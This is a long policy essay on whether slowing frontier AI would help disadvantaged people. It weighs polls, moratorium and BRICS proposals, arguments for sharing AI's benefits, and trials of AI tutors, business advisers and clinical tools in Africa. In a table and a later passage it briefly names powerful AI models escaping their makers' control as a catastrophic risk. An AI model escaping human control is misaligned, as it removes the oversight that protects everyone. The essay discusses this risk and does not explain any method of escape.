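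Khan also thinks Congress should pass new laws, including mandatory tests and perhaps the break-up of the largest companies, so she and Türk differ mainly in emphasis. But her point weakens the argument that disadvantaged people need a pause so the law can catch up. A tenant or patient whom AI has already harmed may have a good case under existing law but no money to bring it. Legal aid and better-funded regulators would help that person sooner than a slowdown would.

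Extra time also helps only if governments use it. More than three years passed between the pause letter and the September statement, and the statement's signatories still find the rules far too weak. They blame technology companies for fighting regulation. A slowdown without conditions would give the companies more time to fight it. Under the moratorium, they could not sell frontier models until the rules existed, so they might stop obstructing new laws and lobby for weak ones instead.

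### What do the people affected want?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% said so and 8% said it was developing too slowly. Wiblin cites figures of 67% and 2% in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He adds that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

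These figures are national totals, which can hide very different views among the poor. If only 30% of the poorest tenth of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but 68% of everyone else did, the total would still be 64%. The same applies to an ethnic minority or an age group of that size. A large majority for caution therefore shows that a slowdown would be popular, but the people it is supposed to protect may not want it.

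Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for its 2026 report and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Opponents of a pause can reasonably cite this result, since many of the people a slowdown is meant to protect live in the more excited regions. They may see more to gain from AI because they have fewer doctors and teachers. But Ipsos surveys people online, and in many poorer countries its respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole, so their excitement is weak evidence of how farmers who have never used a chatbot feel about AI.

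Even a perfect survey would not amount to consent. Before an operation, a patient learns what the surgeon will do and what could go wrong, and can refuse. Someone answering a poll has usually learned nothing about the risks and cannot stop anything by saying no. A majority also cannot consent on a minority's behalf. A student in Jakarta who enjoys using AI for homework has not accepted a chance of catastrophe, and a pensioner in Ohio who is nervous about AI has not agreed to wait longer for a cancer drug.

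The wording of a poll question matters too. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a poll in which Americans preferred human control to speed by eight to one, but few people would say they wanted less human control. It would be more useful to ask poor or sick people how long they would wait for better medicine in return for a given reduction in risk.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) opposes a race to superintelligence without broad scientific agreement and "strong public buy-in". Its logos include those of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. The earlier statement against superintelligence has the same condition, according to People Matters. Neither document specifies which public has to agree. If only Americans have to agree, a few hundred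 million people would decide for eight billion. If everyone has a say, the more enthusiastic countries of Asia, where most people live, could outvote more nervous countries, and people who objected would still bear the risk.

Campaign groups cannot give consent for disadvantaged people either. They may know a lot about these people's problems, and some, like unions, have members who can vote out their leaders. But many choose their own causes, as companies do when they say AI will greatly benefit the poor.

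### Harms that a pause would leave in place

Much of the harm that campaigners describe comes from AI systems already in use, and a pause on training new models would do little to reduce it. Heat Initiative, one of the groups suing the leading AI companies, says chatbots have pushed children towards suicide and that people have used AI tools to make sexual abuse images from children's ordinary photos. But the lawsuit asks the court to stop the development and release of new models, so the existing chatbots and image tools would remain available even if the groups won.

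| Harm | What a training pause would do | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at borders | Nothing; governments already have it | A ban on that use |
| Insurers using AI to deny claims | Nothing | A ban on that use |
| Employers monitoring workers | Very little | Limits on collecting and selling the data |
| Chatbots that endanger children | Prevent riskier new ones, but leave existing ones on sale | Product-safety law |
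| Fraud | Leave criminals today's tools but delay better ones | Better checks by banks and phone companies |
| Loss of entry-level jobs | Delay later losses, while employers adopt existing models | Training and income support |
| Powerful models escaping control | Prevent or delay more dangerous ones | Few, if any |

AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* favours bans on particular uses, such as setting prices or wages with surveillance data, selling data from monitoring workers, and denying health insurance claims with AI. Such bans would protect people from old models as well as new ones. They would also leave a patient free to use AI to understand a diagnosis, which a general ban on deployment might not.

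The civil-society moratorium partly avoids the problem because it covers deployment and sale as well as training. If governments applied it to today's chatbots, it could stop some harm to children and some fraud. But a camera system that identifies migrants may be years old and far from the frontier, so the moratorium could leave it running. The conditions for lifting the moratorium might help migrants more than the moratorium itself, if due diligence and liability also applied to companies selling weaker systems.

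Supporters of a slowdown can answer that it would stop existing harms from getting worse. An AI agent that can run a whole fraud by itself is more dangerous than a chatbot that writes a convincing email, and Türk thinks agents have raised the risks considerably. Governments could also slow the frontier and ban harmful uses at the same time. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" feared that a pause would distract from such bans. Whether it would depends on politicians, who could pass a popular pause and then lose interest in regulating AI in border cameras and benefit systems.

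A pause in training could even increase some existing harms if the spare computing power made today's models cheaper to use. Cheaper AI would help patients who have no doctor, but it would also help fraudsters and make it cheaper for employers to replace staff.

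## The case that access matters more than pace

Some think that how disadvantaged people fare will depend less on how fast frontier AI advances than on who can use AI, adapt it to local needs and help govern it, whereas opponents and supporters of a pause both treat speed as the main factor. An opinion piece in ITWeb (2026), a South African technology site, argues that the objective "should not be to slow innovation" but to make it safe, accountable and accessible, because otherwise poorer countries may supply data and buy finished products without helping to build or govern them.

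Obstetric forceps are a good example. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, describe how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1723 a Flemish surgeon demonstrated his own similar instrument, and within a decade forceps were standard practice. If the Chamberlens had invented forceps twenty years later but published the design at once, women would have had them most of a century sooner.

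Volvo did the opposite in 1959, when it let other carmakers use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The design has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

A company that reserves its best AI model for itself is in some ways like the Chamberlens, the family who kept their obstetric forceps secret. But the company may have a better reason for secrecy, because an AI model, unlike forceps, might be used to attack a power grid.

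### Does everyone have a claim to benefit?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the "Central Claim" that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. By "advanced" they mean technologies that transform many parts of life and could do enormous good. A material benefit is something a person receives. A farmer without an internet connection, like two billion other people, gets nothing from a free chatbot, but he does benefit if a nurse uses AI to help treat him. Inventors may still earn more than everyone else, as long as they don't keep all the benefits.

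Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base one of their five arguments on human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". People also have rights to necessities such as food, health care and schooling. When a technology, such as a drug in an epidemic, is the only way to provide a necessity, people's claim to it can override its owner's exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would extend this to technologies that are merely the best practical way to provide a necessity.

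They need the extension because they accept that few everyday uses of AI are necessary for anyone's rights yet. They point to mobile phones, which have helped people in poor countries earn, learn and cope with emergencies without waiting for better institutions. Phones are good evidence that technology can help, but weaker evidence that AI is the best way to meet a given need. A clinic, for example, might help its patients more by hiring another nurse than by buying an AI subscription.

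Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer three objections to the argument from rights:

- **It may cover only some technologies.** They reply that people's entitlements grow with what technology makes possible. If AI makes much better health care feasible, a decent minimum will come to include more.
- **Governments have these duties, and companies don't.** When governments fail, they reply, the duty can pass to whoever is best able to help. On another view, everyone has such duties from the start but can choose how to fulfil them.
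- **The claim ends once basic needs are met.** They concede this, and turn to other arguments for a claim without an upper limit.

The argument from global benefit has no such limit. It rests on the principle that anyone who can do enormous good at a "minor cost" to themselves has a duty to do it. Many people would accept this principle even though they reject the more demanding view that we must always do whatever produces the most good.

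The obvious objection is that frontier AI costs a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should judge the cost relative to the gain, and that it is probably minor compared with the gains to billions of people. This makes the principle much more demanding than it first appears. By this standard, giving away half one's income to save a thousand lives is a minor cost, though few people would call it minor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters.

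The answer is simpler for models that already exist, because the company has already paid to train them. Sharing them costs only the computing power and support that the extra users need, so they meet the "minor cost" condition more easily than models nobody has built yet.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's other arguments depend less on generosity. One is that where people are born shapes their lives unfairly. A child in sub-Saharan Africa, for example, is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one in a high-income country. Another is that AI companies draw on centuries of shared knowledge and on the work of teachers, miners and taxpayers around the world. The companies actively collect public knowledge and make money from it, so the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that people owe nothing for public goods they passively receive doesn't cover them. The last argument is that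 the rules of world trade treat poor countries unjustly, and that those who gain from the rules should help put this right.

Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so he is arguing that his own employer owes something to everyone. How much it owes remains open. The two philosophers allow ordinary sales to count toward meeting this obligation where prices don't keep many people out, but they doubt that markets alone will be enough.

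Most of these arguments support access to existing technology more clearly than they support faster development. People can be entitled to share in an invention without anyone being obliged to make the next one. The argument from global benefit is the exception, because a duty to do a great deal of good when it requires little sacrifice may include a duty to avoid needless delay.

### What developing countries asked for

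On 12 September 2026, the leaders of BRICS, a group of mostly developing countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted the New Delhi Declaration. According to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), they called for wider access to AI resources, safeguards against AI's risks, a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem" and fair payment for people whose work companies use to train AI. Meeting these demands does not require slowing frontier AI development.

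They also promised to carry out their July 2025 statement on AI. D'Auria, writing for BRICS Brasil, reports that the statement gives every country the right to benefit from, use and develop AI. A right to develop AI would conflict with a moratorium on all development, but much less with a limit on only the most capable models.

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went further the next day. His *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth* proposes that BRICS set up an international body for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. The proposal also includes principles of human control, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, and safeguards that grow stronger as models become more capable. Its last part, according to iAfrica's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*, is simultaneous investment in developing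 countries' own AI capacity.

An independent evaluator could help poor countries even if frontier development continued at its present speed. A health ministry could learn whether a model gives safe advice in Zulu, for example, without relying on the company that sells it. Ramaphosa also wants governance to advance as fast as AI, which governments could achieve by governing faster, slowing AI or both. Governing faster can be hard, as his own government showed in April when it withdrew its draft AI policy because the reference list contained invented academic citations.

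According to an Uppsala University (2026) memo, if mid-sized economies adopt foreign frontier AI, its owners can cut them off, but if they don't, they may fall irreversibly behind. The memo proposes that these economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models. That would reduce their dependence but add another developer to the race. A poor country without much computing power or energy to contribute might only exchange one foreign supplier for another.

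ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach* reports that Ramaphosa supports Chinese president Xi Jinping's proposal for a BRICS "AI ecosystem". Countries that joined might come to depend on China instead of the United States. A government's access to AI also doesn't guarantee that its poorest citizens get anything from it. Officials could use a national data centre to run an AI medical adviser or to monitor their critics.

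On 21 September Ramaphosa and Kenya's president, William Ruto, joined 20 other political leaders in a wider appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders ask companies to accept compulsory tests before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluators. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help check compliance and bring states together when AI crosses defined levels of capability.

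The leaders want to achieve this "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This demand is weaker than the Central Claim, because governments could meet it by freezing everyone's access where it is now, and because it doesn't cover gaps between rich and poor people in the same country. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories.

The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the appeal doesn't directly propose a slowdown. According to the Hindustan Times (2026), it is not binding and doesn't specify what level of capability would bring states together. The countries with the most power over frontier AI also did not sign it. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees.

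### How fast can institutions change?

The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a related reason to doubt that the frontier's pace matters so much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that the speed of AI's effects will be limited more by how slowly people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities progress. They think this is often ignored both by company leaders who promise a century of progress in a few years and by critics of the industry who want to keep society safe mainly by slowing capabilities.

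Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose it takes two years to find a drug and eight to test it. AI that found drugs instantly would save two years, while cutting the testing time by a third would save two years and eight months. They therefore want governments to ask how to make trials faster, for instance by doing more tests on computers.

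If they are right, a short pause would delay fewer benefits than its opponents fear. A new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and hospitals, but a criminal can use a new hacking tool on the day it appears. Slow institutions could therefore hold back the benefits of AI more than its dangers, which is a reason to slow frontier development while institutions catch up.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They object when people use the time only to protect existing arrangements, and cite bans on AI legal advice as an example. They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Someone who can't afford a lawyer would gain nothing from a slowdown that left a ban on AI legal advice in place.

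### Slowing the frontier and paying for access

Governments could slow frontier AI development and pay for disadvantaged people to use existing models. Suppose again that a year's use of an AI medical adviser gives someone without a doctor 10 extra days of healthy life, and that next year's model would give 12. In this example, 10% of people without doctors have access now, and a subsidy would raise this to 30%. The table shows the average gain next year across everyone without a doctor.

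| Share with access | Frontier continues | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 1.2 days | 1 day |
| Three-tenths | 3.6 days | 3 days |

In this example access matters far more than pace, because a pause combined with the subsidy gives these people two and a half times the benefit of a faster frontier alone. The combined policy leaves them better off whenever it increases access by a larger factor than the pause reduces the model's usefulness. If next year's model were ten times as useful as today's, even universal access to today's model would only match what they would have gained without the policy.

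But the table also shows that they would do best with the subsidy and no pause, so the subsidy can't justify the pause by itself. The pause has to prevent harm worth at least 0.6 days per person or make the subsidy possible.

If AI might kill everyone, even a small reduction in that risk would prevent that much harm. For someone with 30 years left to live, lowering the risk by one in 18,000 would be enough. A pause might also make the subsidy easier to get, since companies would have spare computing power and rich governments would want poorer ones to join an agreement. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts ozone-damaging chemicals, came to include a fund for developing countries.

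Gabriel and Kasirzadeh discuss several ways to pay, each of which has a weakness during a slowdown:

| Who would pay | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' richer customers | Higher prices for them cover cheap or free use elsewhere | Companies can end the discount when money is short |
| Governments and other donors | A global fund for AI, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for | Donors may not keep paying |
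| AI companies' owners | A "Windfall Trust" for all living people takes a share of the returns | It collects little if a slowdown reduces profits |

The cost could be fairly modest. If running an AI adviser cost $5 a year per person, and connections, translation and training local staff cost another $15, serving 200 million people would cost $4 billion a year. That is 4% of the revenue of companies that together earned $100 billion. According to iAfrica, the BRICS countries' development bank launched a $5 billion fund for AI infrastructure in 2025. That amount would cover these costs for 15 months.

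Three-quarters of the money in this example is spent on things other than running the model. It might pay for training nurses to use an adviser, for tests in local languages and for smaller models that work on ordinary phones. Computing power alone would probably achieve less, as the economic model by Björkegren and his colleagues suggested.

The main political danger is that governments would impose the slowdown and never pay the subsidy. The slowdown alone would satisfy voters who worry about AI, and most of the people who needed the subsidy would live abroad. Poorer countries could protect themselves by insisting that donors pay several years of the subsidy in advance, or that the limits on AI lapse if payments stop. Letting the limits lapse would be risky if they were preventing a catastrophe.

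Governments can also withdraw access after promising it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hospital that had built services around either model could have lost those services.

### Cures, catastrophes and the limits of sharing

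People who want faster progress can reply that no amount of access to less capable AI can replace a cure that nobody has found. Suppose that each year one in a thousand people without a doctor dies of a disease that only more capable AI could cure, and that each loses 30 years of life. A year's delay could then shorten lives in this group by up to 11 days per person. The combined policy gains them 1.8 days compared with faster frontier progress and no subsidy. The group would be worse off overall if, without the delay, more than about one in six of those who died would have received the cure in time.

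Better sharing can strengthen the case for speed, because each year of delay in finding a cure harms poor people much more if a well-funded programme would deliver it to all of them. So even if access matters more than pace today, pace should become more important as access improves. Faster trials could make up for some of the delay, but not for a treatment that existing AI can't discover.

Supporters of a slowdown reply that sharing the benefits of AI doesn't reduce a catastrophic risk that everyone faces. Cheap AI lessons for a child in Nairobi wouldn't help prevent a more powerful model from escaping its makers' control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that developers may owe compensation to people they expose to risk, but compensation doesn't reduce the risk. They treat control of the risks as a separate question from the Central Claim, which concerns benefits.

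Some kinds of sharing could make the danger worse. If a company published the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons, terrorists would have the same access to it as village clinics. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing dangerous knowledge, and suggest that people could benefit through tools or services instead. For instance, a company could let clinics ask medical questions but refuse requests for help with a weapon.

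However, people who use a model through a company's service depend on that company and its government, as the June directive showed. Published weights are much harder to take back, so a clinic is less likely to lose access to them, but this also makes them more dangerous if the model is powerful. This tradeoff is mildest for older and smaller models, which a clinic could own outright with less danger to others.

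## What trials show when disadvantaged people use AI

Wider access to AI is worthwhile only if the tools help the people who get them. The best way to find out is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a tool, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. Researchers have run several such trials in African schools, clinics and small businesses. The results are good for schools and much less clear for clinics and businesses. In several of the trials, weaker users gained less than stronger ones.

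### English and maths lessons

The Nigerian after-school programme that Hospodářské noviny held up as an example ran in nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Pupils of about 15 could volunteer for extra English sessions, and a lottery gave places to 657 of them, according to *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues. The 671 who lost the lottery had only their normal classes.

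The winners spent 90 minutes in a computer lab twice a week for six weeks, working in pairs at a shared computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers opened each session with a prepared prompt that steered the chatbot towards explaining and asking questions instead of giving answers. They then walked round the room to keep the pairs on task.

At the end, the tutored pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.24 higher on the English questions alone. They also scored 0.21 higher on the schools' end-of-term English exam. That exam is more convincing because the schools set it independently and it covered much more than the sessions did.

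Pupils at every level gained, but those who already had good marks and those from better-off homes gained more. For many of the poorer pupils, the sessions were among the first times they had used a computer. Girls gained more than boys, though De Simone and colleagues warn that this may be due to one girls-only school that had done worse than the others beforehand.

Only 64% of the lottery's winners and 50% of its losers took the trial's final test, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The effect stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues used a cautious method to account for this difference. It fell by half, to 0.16, when they left out the largest school, which had a third of the pupils. The winners also got up to 18 hours of extra English with a teacher in the room. De Simone and colleagues doubt that this explains the gain, because human tutoring does little in large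 groups, but they suggest that a future trial include pupils who get a human tutor and no AI.

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) reports a trial in Ghana of Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through a messaging app on a phone. The trial covered 11 schools run by Rising Academies. In five of them, pupils worked on Rori by themselves for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, with a teacher present to fix technical problems. Pupils in the other six had only their usual maths lessons. The Rori pupils improved by 0.36 standard deviations more. Some of that may come from the extra hour of maths a week, and with only 11 schools, one unusually good headteacher could shift the result.

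Both trials used systems from before 2025. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a later trial of newer models in 12 government-supported schools in the Port Loko District of Sierra Leone. It ran from October to December 2025 with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. In half of the classes, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini's "Guided Learning" feature for two of their four weekly maths lessons, which their teachers had planned. The other classes carried on as usual. Because the AI lessons replaced ordinary ones, extra teaching time can't explain the difference between the two groups.

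The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and paid an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests.

Again the stronger pupils gained more. The effect grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting level. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average could expect to gain about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below, about 0.06. Google's researchers write that new classroom technology often widens gaps, and that better AI will not by itself prevent this. They suspect that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers hold the weaker pupils back.

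### "Two years of learning in six weeks"

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average. On a test marked out of 100 with a standard deviation of 15 marks, a gain of 0.31 standard deviations is just under five marks. It would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 past about 12 others.

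That sounds much less dramatic than the claim that made the Nigerian trial famous, that pupils gained as much in six weeks as they normally would in 1.5 to 2 years. De Simone and colleagues based these figures on a conversion by the economists David Evans and Fei Yuan, who compared how well adults with different amounts of schooling could read in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam. On average, one standard deviation corresponded to 4.7 to 6.5 years of school, as a World Bank blog post explains. The Nigerian figures match the upper end of that range.

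| Years of school per standard deviation | English only (0.24) | Whole test (0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 (upper estimate) | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 4.7 (lower estimate) | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.7 (an American example) | 0.4 years | 0.5 years |

The last row uses an illustration from *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics* (Baird and Pane, 2019), in which a gain of 0.13 standard deviations equals 0.22 years of learning. The same improvement converts to four times as many "years" in the first row as in the last because pupils in the five poorer countries learn so little in an ordinary year. The two-year figure therefore reflects the weakness of the schools as much as the quality of the chatbots.

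The conversion has other problems here. None of the five countries is Nigeria, and the comparison between adults may not match what 15-year-olds learn in a year. The two-year figure also includes the questions about AI and digital skills. Pupils who had just spent six weeks with a chatbot knew more about AI, and ordinary English lessons would not have taught them that, however long they lasted.

BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, stretched the claim further by running Jaiyeola's report under the headline *AI seen reducing students' two-year work to six weeks*. The pupils studied topics from the first-year syllabus and answered more questions correctly than their classmates did, but they did not complete two years of work. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) warns that converting results into years has major flaws, even though it seems easy to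 understand.

Standard deviations can mislead too, because the same gain looks bigger when pupils' scores are close together. The Center for Global Development's *A Standard Deviation of What?* compares reading programmes in poorer countries and finds that one extra word read per minute equalled anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 standard deviations. Another example is a trial in Bogotá that gave an AI tool to teachers rather than pupils. Halfway through, pupils in the schools with the tool averaged 34.8% on a test and the others 31.6%, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* Their extra improvement was between 0.22 and 0.46 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, who ran the trial, call the results exploratory until the final data are in.

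The Nigerian result is impressive even without the conversion. The programme's effect on the schools' own exam was about twice the median effect on test scores in trials of education programmes in poorer countries, which is 0.10 standard deviations. It cost about $48 per pupil. De Simone and colleagues overstate the likely benefit when they predict that a full school year would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. The top of that range would put an average pupil in the top 2%, and the prediction assumes that pupils would keep gaining at the same rate all year.

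### Business advice over WhatsApp

The trial with the most worrying result for weaker users took place in Kenya in 2023 and is reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements and gave half of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which answered questions with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a business training guide. Hardly anyone seems to have used the guide, since only one of the 640 owners mentioned it when describing changes to their business.

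On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on self-reported revenue and profit. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, it made businesses that had been performing below the median before the trial do nearly 10% worse, and may have made those above the median do over 15% better.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different parts of the advice. Weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes a cybercafe owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

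Generic advice, such as to cut prices, could do harm. Suppose a shopkeeper buys bread at 50 shillings a loaf and sells it at 60. Cutting the price by 5% lowers her profit on each loaf from 10 shillings to 7, so she would have to sell 43% more bread to earn the same profit. If the shop next door also cuts its prices, she may not sell any more.

"Weaker" here means only that a business earned less than the median in this group. The median owner was 26 and had a college degree, so the participants were not the poorest or least educated traders in Kenya. A market seller who struggles to read might have more trouble telling good advice from bad, or might ignore the adviser and lose nothing.

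GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might give fewer generic answers. Two later trials could help settle this. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson 2026) describes a trial in Kampala in which half of the entrepreneurs get an AI mentor designed to help them understand their customers. In Tanzania, Innovations for Poverty Action and its partners are testing a voice chatbot and a digital training course with 1,200 business owners, partly to help them borrow sensibly.

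### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool reads the officer's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. OpenAI, which worked with Penda on a study of the tool, reports that across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), also found 13% fewer treatment errors, but the results depended on an active effort to get officers to use the tool.

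A randomised trial has since tested whether fewer errors lead to healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw about 9,700 patients who had agreed to take part, and a panel of experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

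Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups of officers saw different numbers of patients in each clinic, and after adjusting for this, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures to one more, so they could not rule out that the tool made no difference. They found no sign that the effect varied with patients' age or sex.

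Experts judged that the officers with AI Consult wrote better notes and chose more appropriate treatments. But the officers were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever, or at diagnosing high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. The model cost four US cents per patient to run, and average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents, though setting up and maintaining such a system adds to the cost.

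Officers often didn't take the tool's advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed only a fifth of the warnings and ignored nearly a quarter. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow a warning were unjustified. A more accurate model could not have improved the warnings much, but fewer warnings or better training in how to use them might have helped.

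The trial may also have missed rare but important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credits the AI tool with making her refer him to a specialist, who found a heart defect. One case can't show that the tool helps on average, but the trial was too small to detect a modest drop in deaths. Agweyu and colleagues write that this would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda also audits its officers regularly, so the tool may do more good in clinics with lower standards.

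### Customer-support workers

Low-skilled workers gained the most from an AI assistant in a study of 5,172 customer-support agents (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025, *Generative AI at Work*). The assistant was based on GPT-3, which is even older than GPT-4. The company introduced it gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet, but this was not a randomised trial.

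Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster and slightly worse. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled agents. They think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who already had them. The assistant also improved agents' English, particularly among those outside the United States.

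Later studies suggest that such gains can last after people stop using AI, but not for everyone. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites an experiment in which adults with less education kept some of their improvement on a task once they no longer had AI. In other studies it cites, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, and programmers who learned a new tool with AI's help did substantially worse when tested on it.

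### When do weaker users gain?

| Setting | Task | Guidance for users | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools in Nigeria | Exercises on set topics | Teachers and prepared prompts | Stronger and better-off pupils |
| Schools in Sierra Leone | Exercises on set topics | Lessons planned by teachers | Stronger pupils |
| Small businesses in Kenya | Running a business | Brief training at the start | Stronger businesses; weaker ones lost |
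| Customer support | Answering customers | Suggestions based on the best agents' work | Less skilled workers |

How much people gain from AI seems to depend mostly on the kind of task. A support agent can often send a suggested reply almost unchanged, so a novice with an AI assistant can do nearly as well as an expert. A shopkeeper has to decide which of several suggestions suits her customers, rent and rivals, which takes the same judgement that made some businesses successful. Disadvantaged people are therefore more likely to gain from a tool with a narrow job, such as filling in a benefits form, than from a general adviser on how to escape poverty.

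Learning fits this pattern less well, because copying an answer stops a pupil from learning. In a trial in Türkiye that De Simone and colleagues describe, an AI maths tutor could harm learning when pupils relied on it too much, and did more good when its instructions prevented this. Contractor and Reyes found something similar in a trial with 211 American undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic. Some were allowed to use AI, mostly GPT-4o, and a week later they scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI. The gain lasted among students who had asked the AI to explain things and faded among those who had let it write their essay. However, the students chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed in other ways, and few students used it only for writing.

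Supervision can prevent such misuse. In Sierra Leone, only 5% of pupils' conversations with Gemini focused on getting a direct answer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools, in which human tutors checked an AI's messages before pupils saw them. Pupils taught this way learned at least as much as those who had a human tutor. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review of many studies of AI in maths lessons, concludes that AI may help most alongside regular teaching and in activities led by a teacher or tutor.

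But stronger pupils gained more than weaker ones in both the Nigerian and the Sierra Leonean classrooms, even though teachers were present. A pupil who reads slowly has to get through the chatbot's explanation before learning any maths from it. Working in pairs may help if the better reader reads aloud, but the weaker pupil may end up only watching. Extra lessons in basic reading, or an AI tutor that talks, might help these pupils more than a more capable chatbot.

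A familiar language matters for the same reason. The Nigerian prompts used local names and customs, and the Tanzanian trial is testing a chatbot that people can talk to. Another approach is to give the tool to trained workers who serve poor people. Penda's patients never saw AI Consult, so they could benefit from it without being able to read, type or speak English.

Whether a wider gap counts against a tool depends on what "disproportionate" means. In Nigeria, the tutor helped weaker pupils less than stronger ones, but it still helped them. The weaker Kenyan businesses were worse off with AI, which is a much stronger objection.

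### People the trials left out

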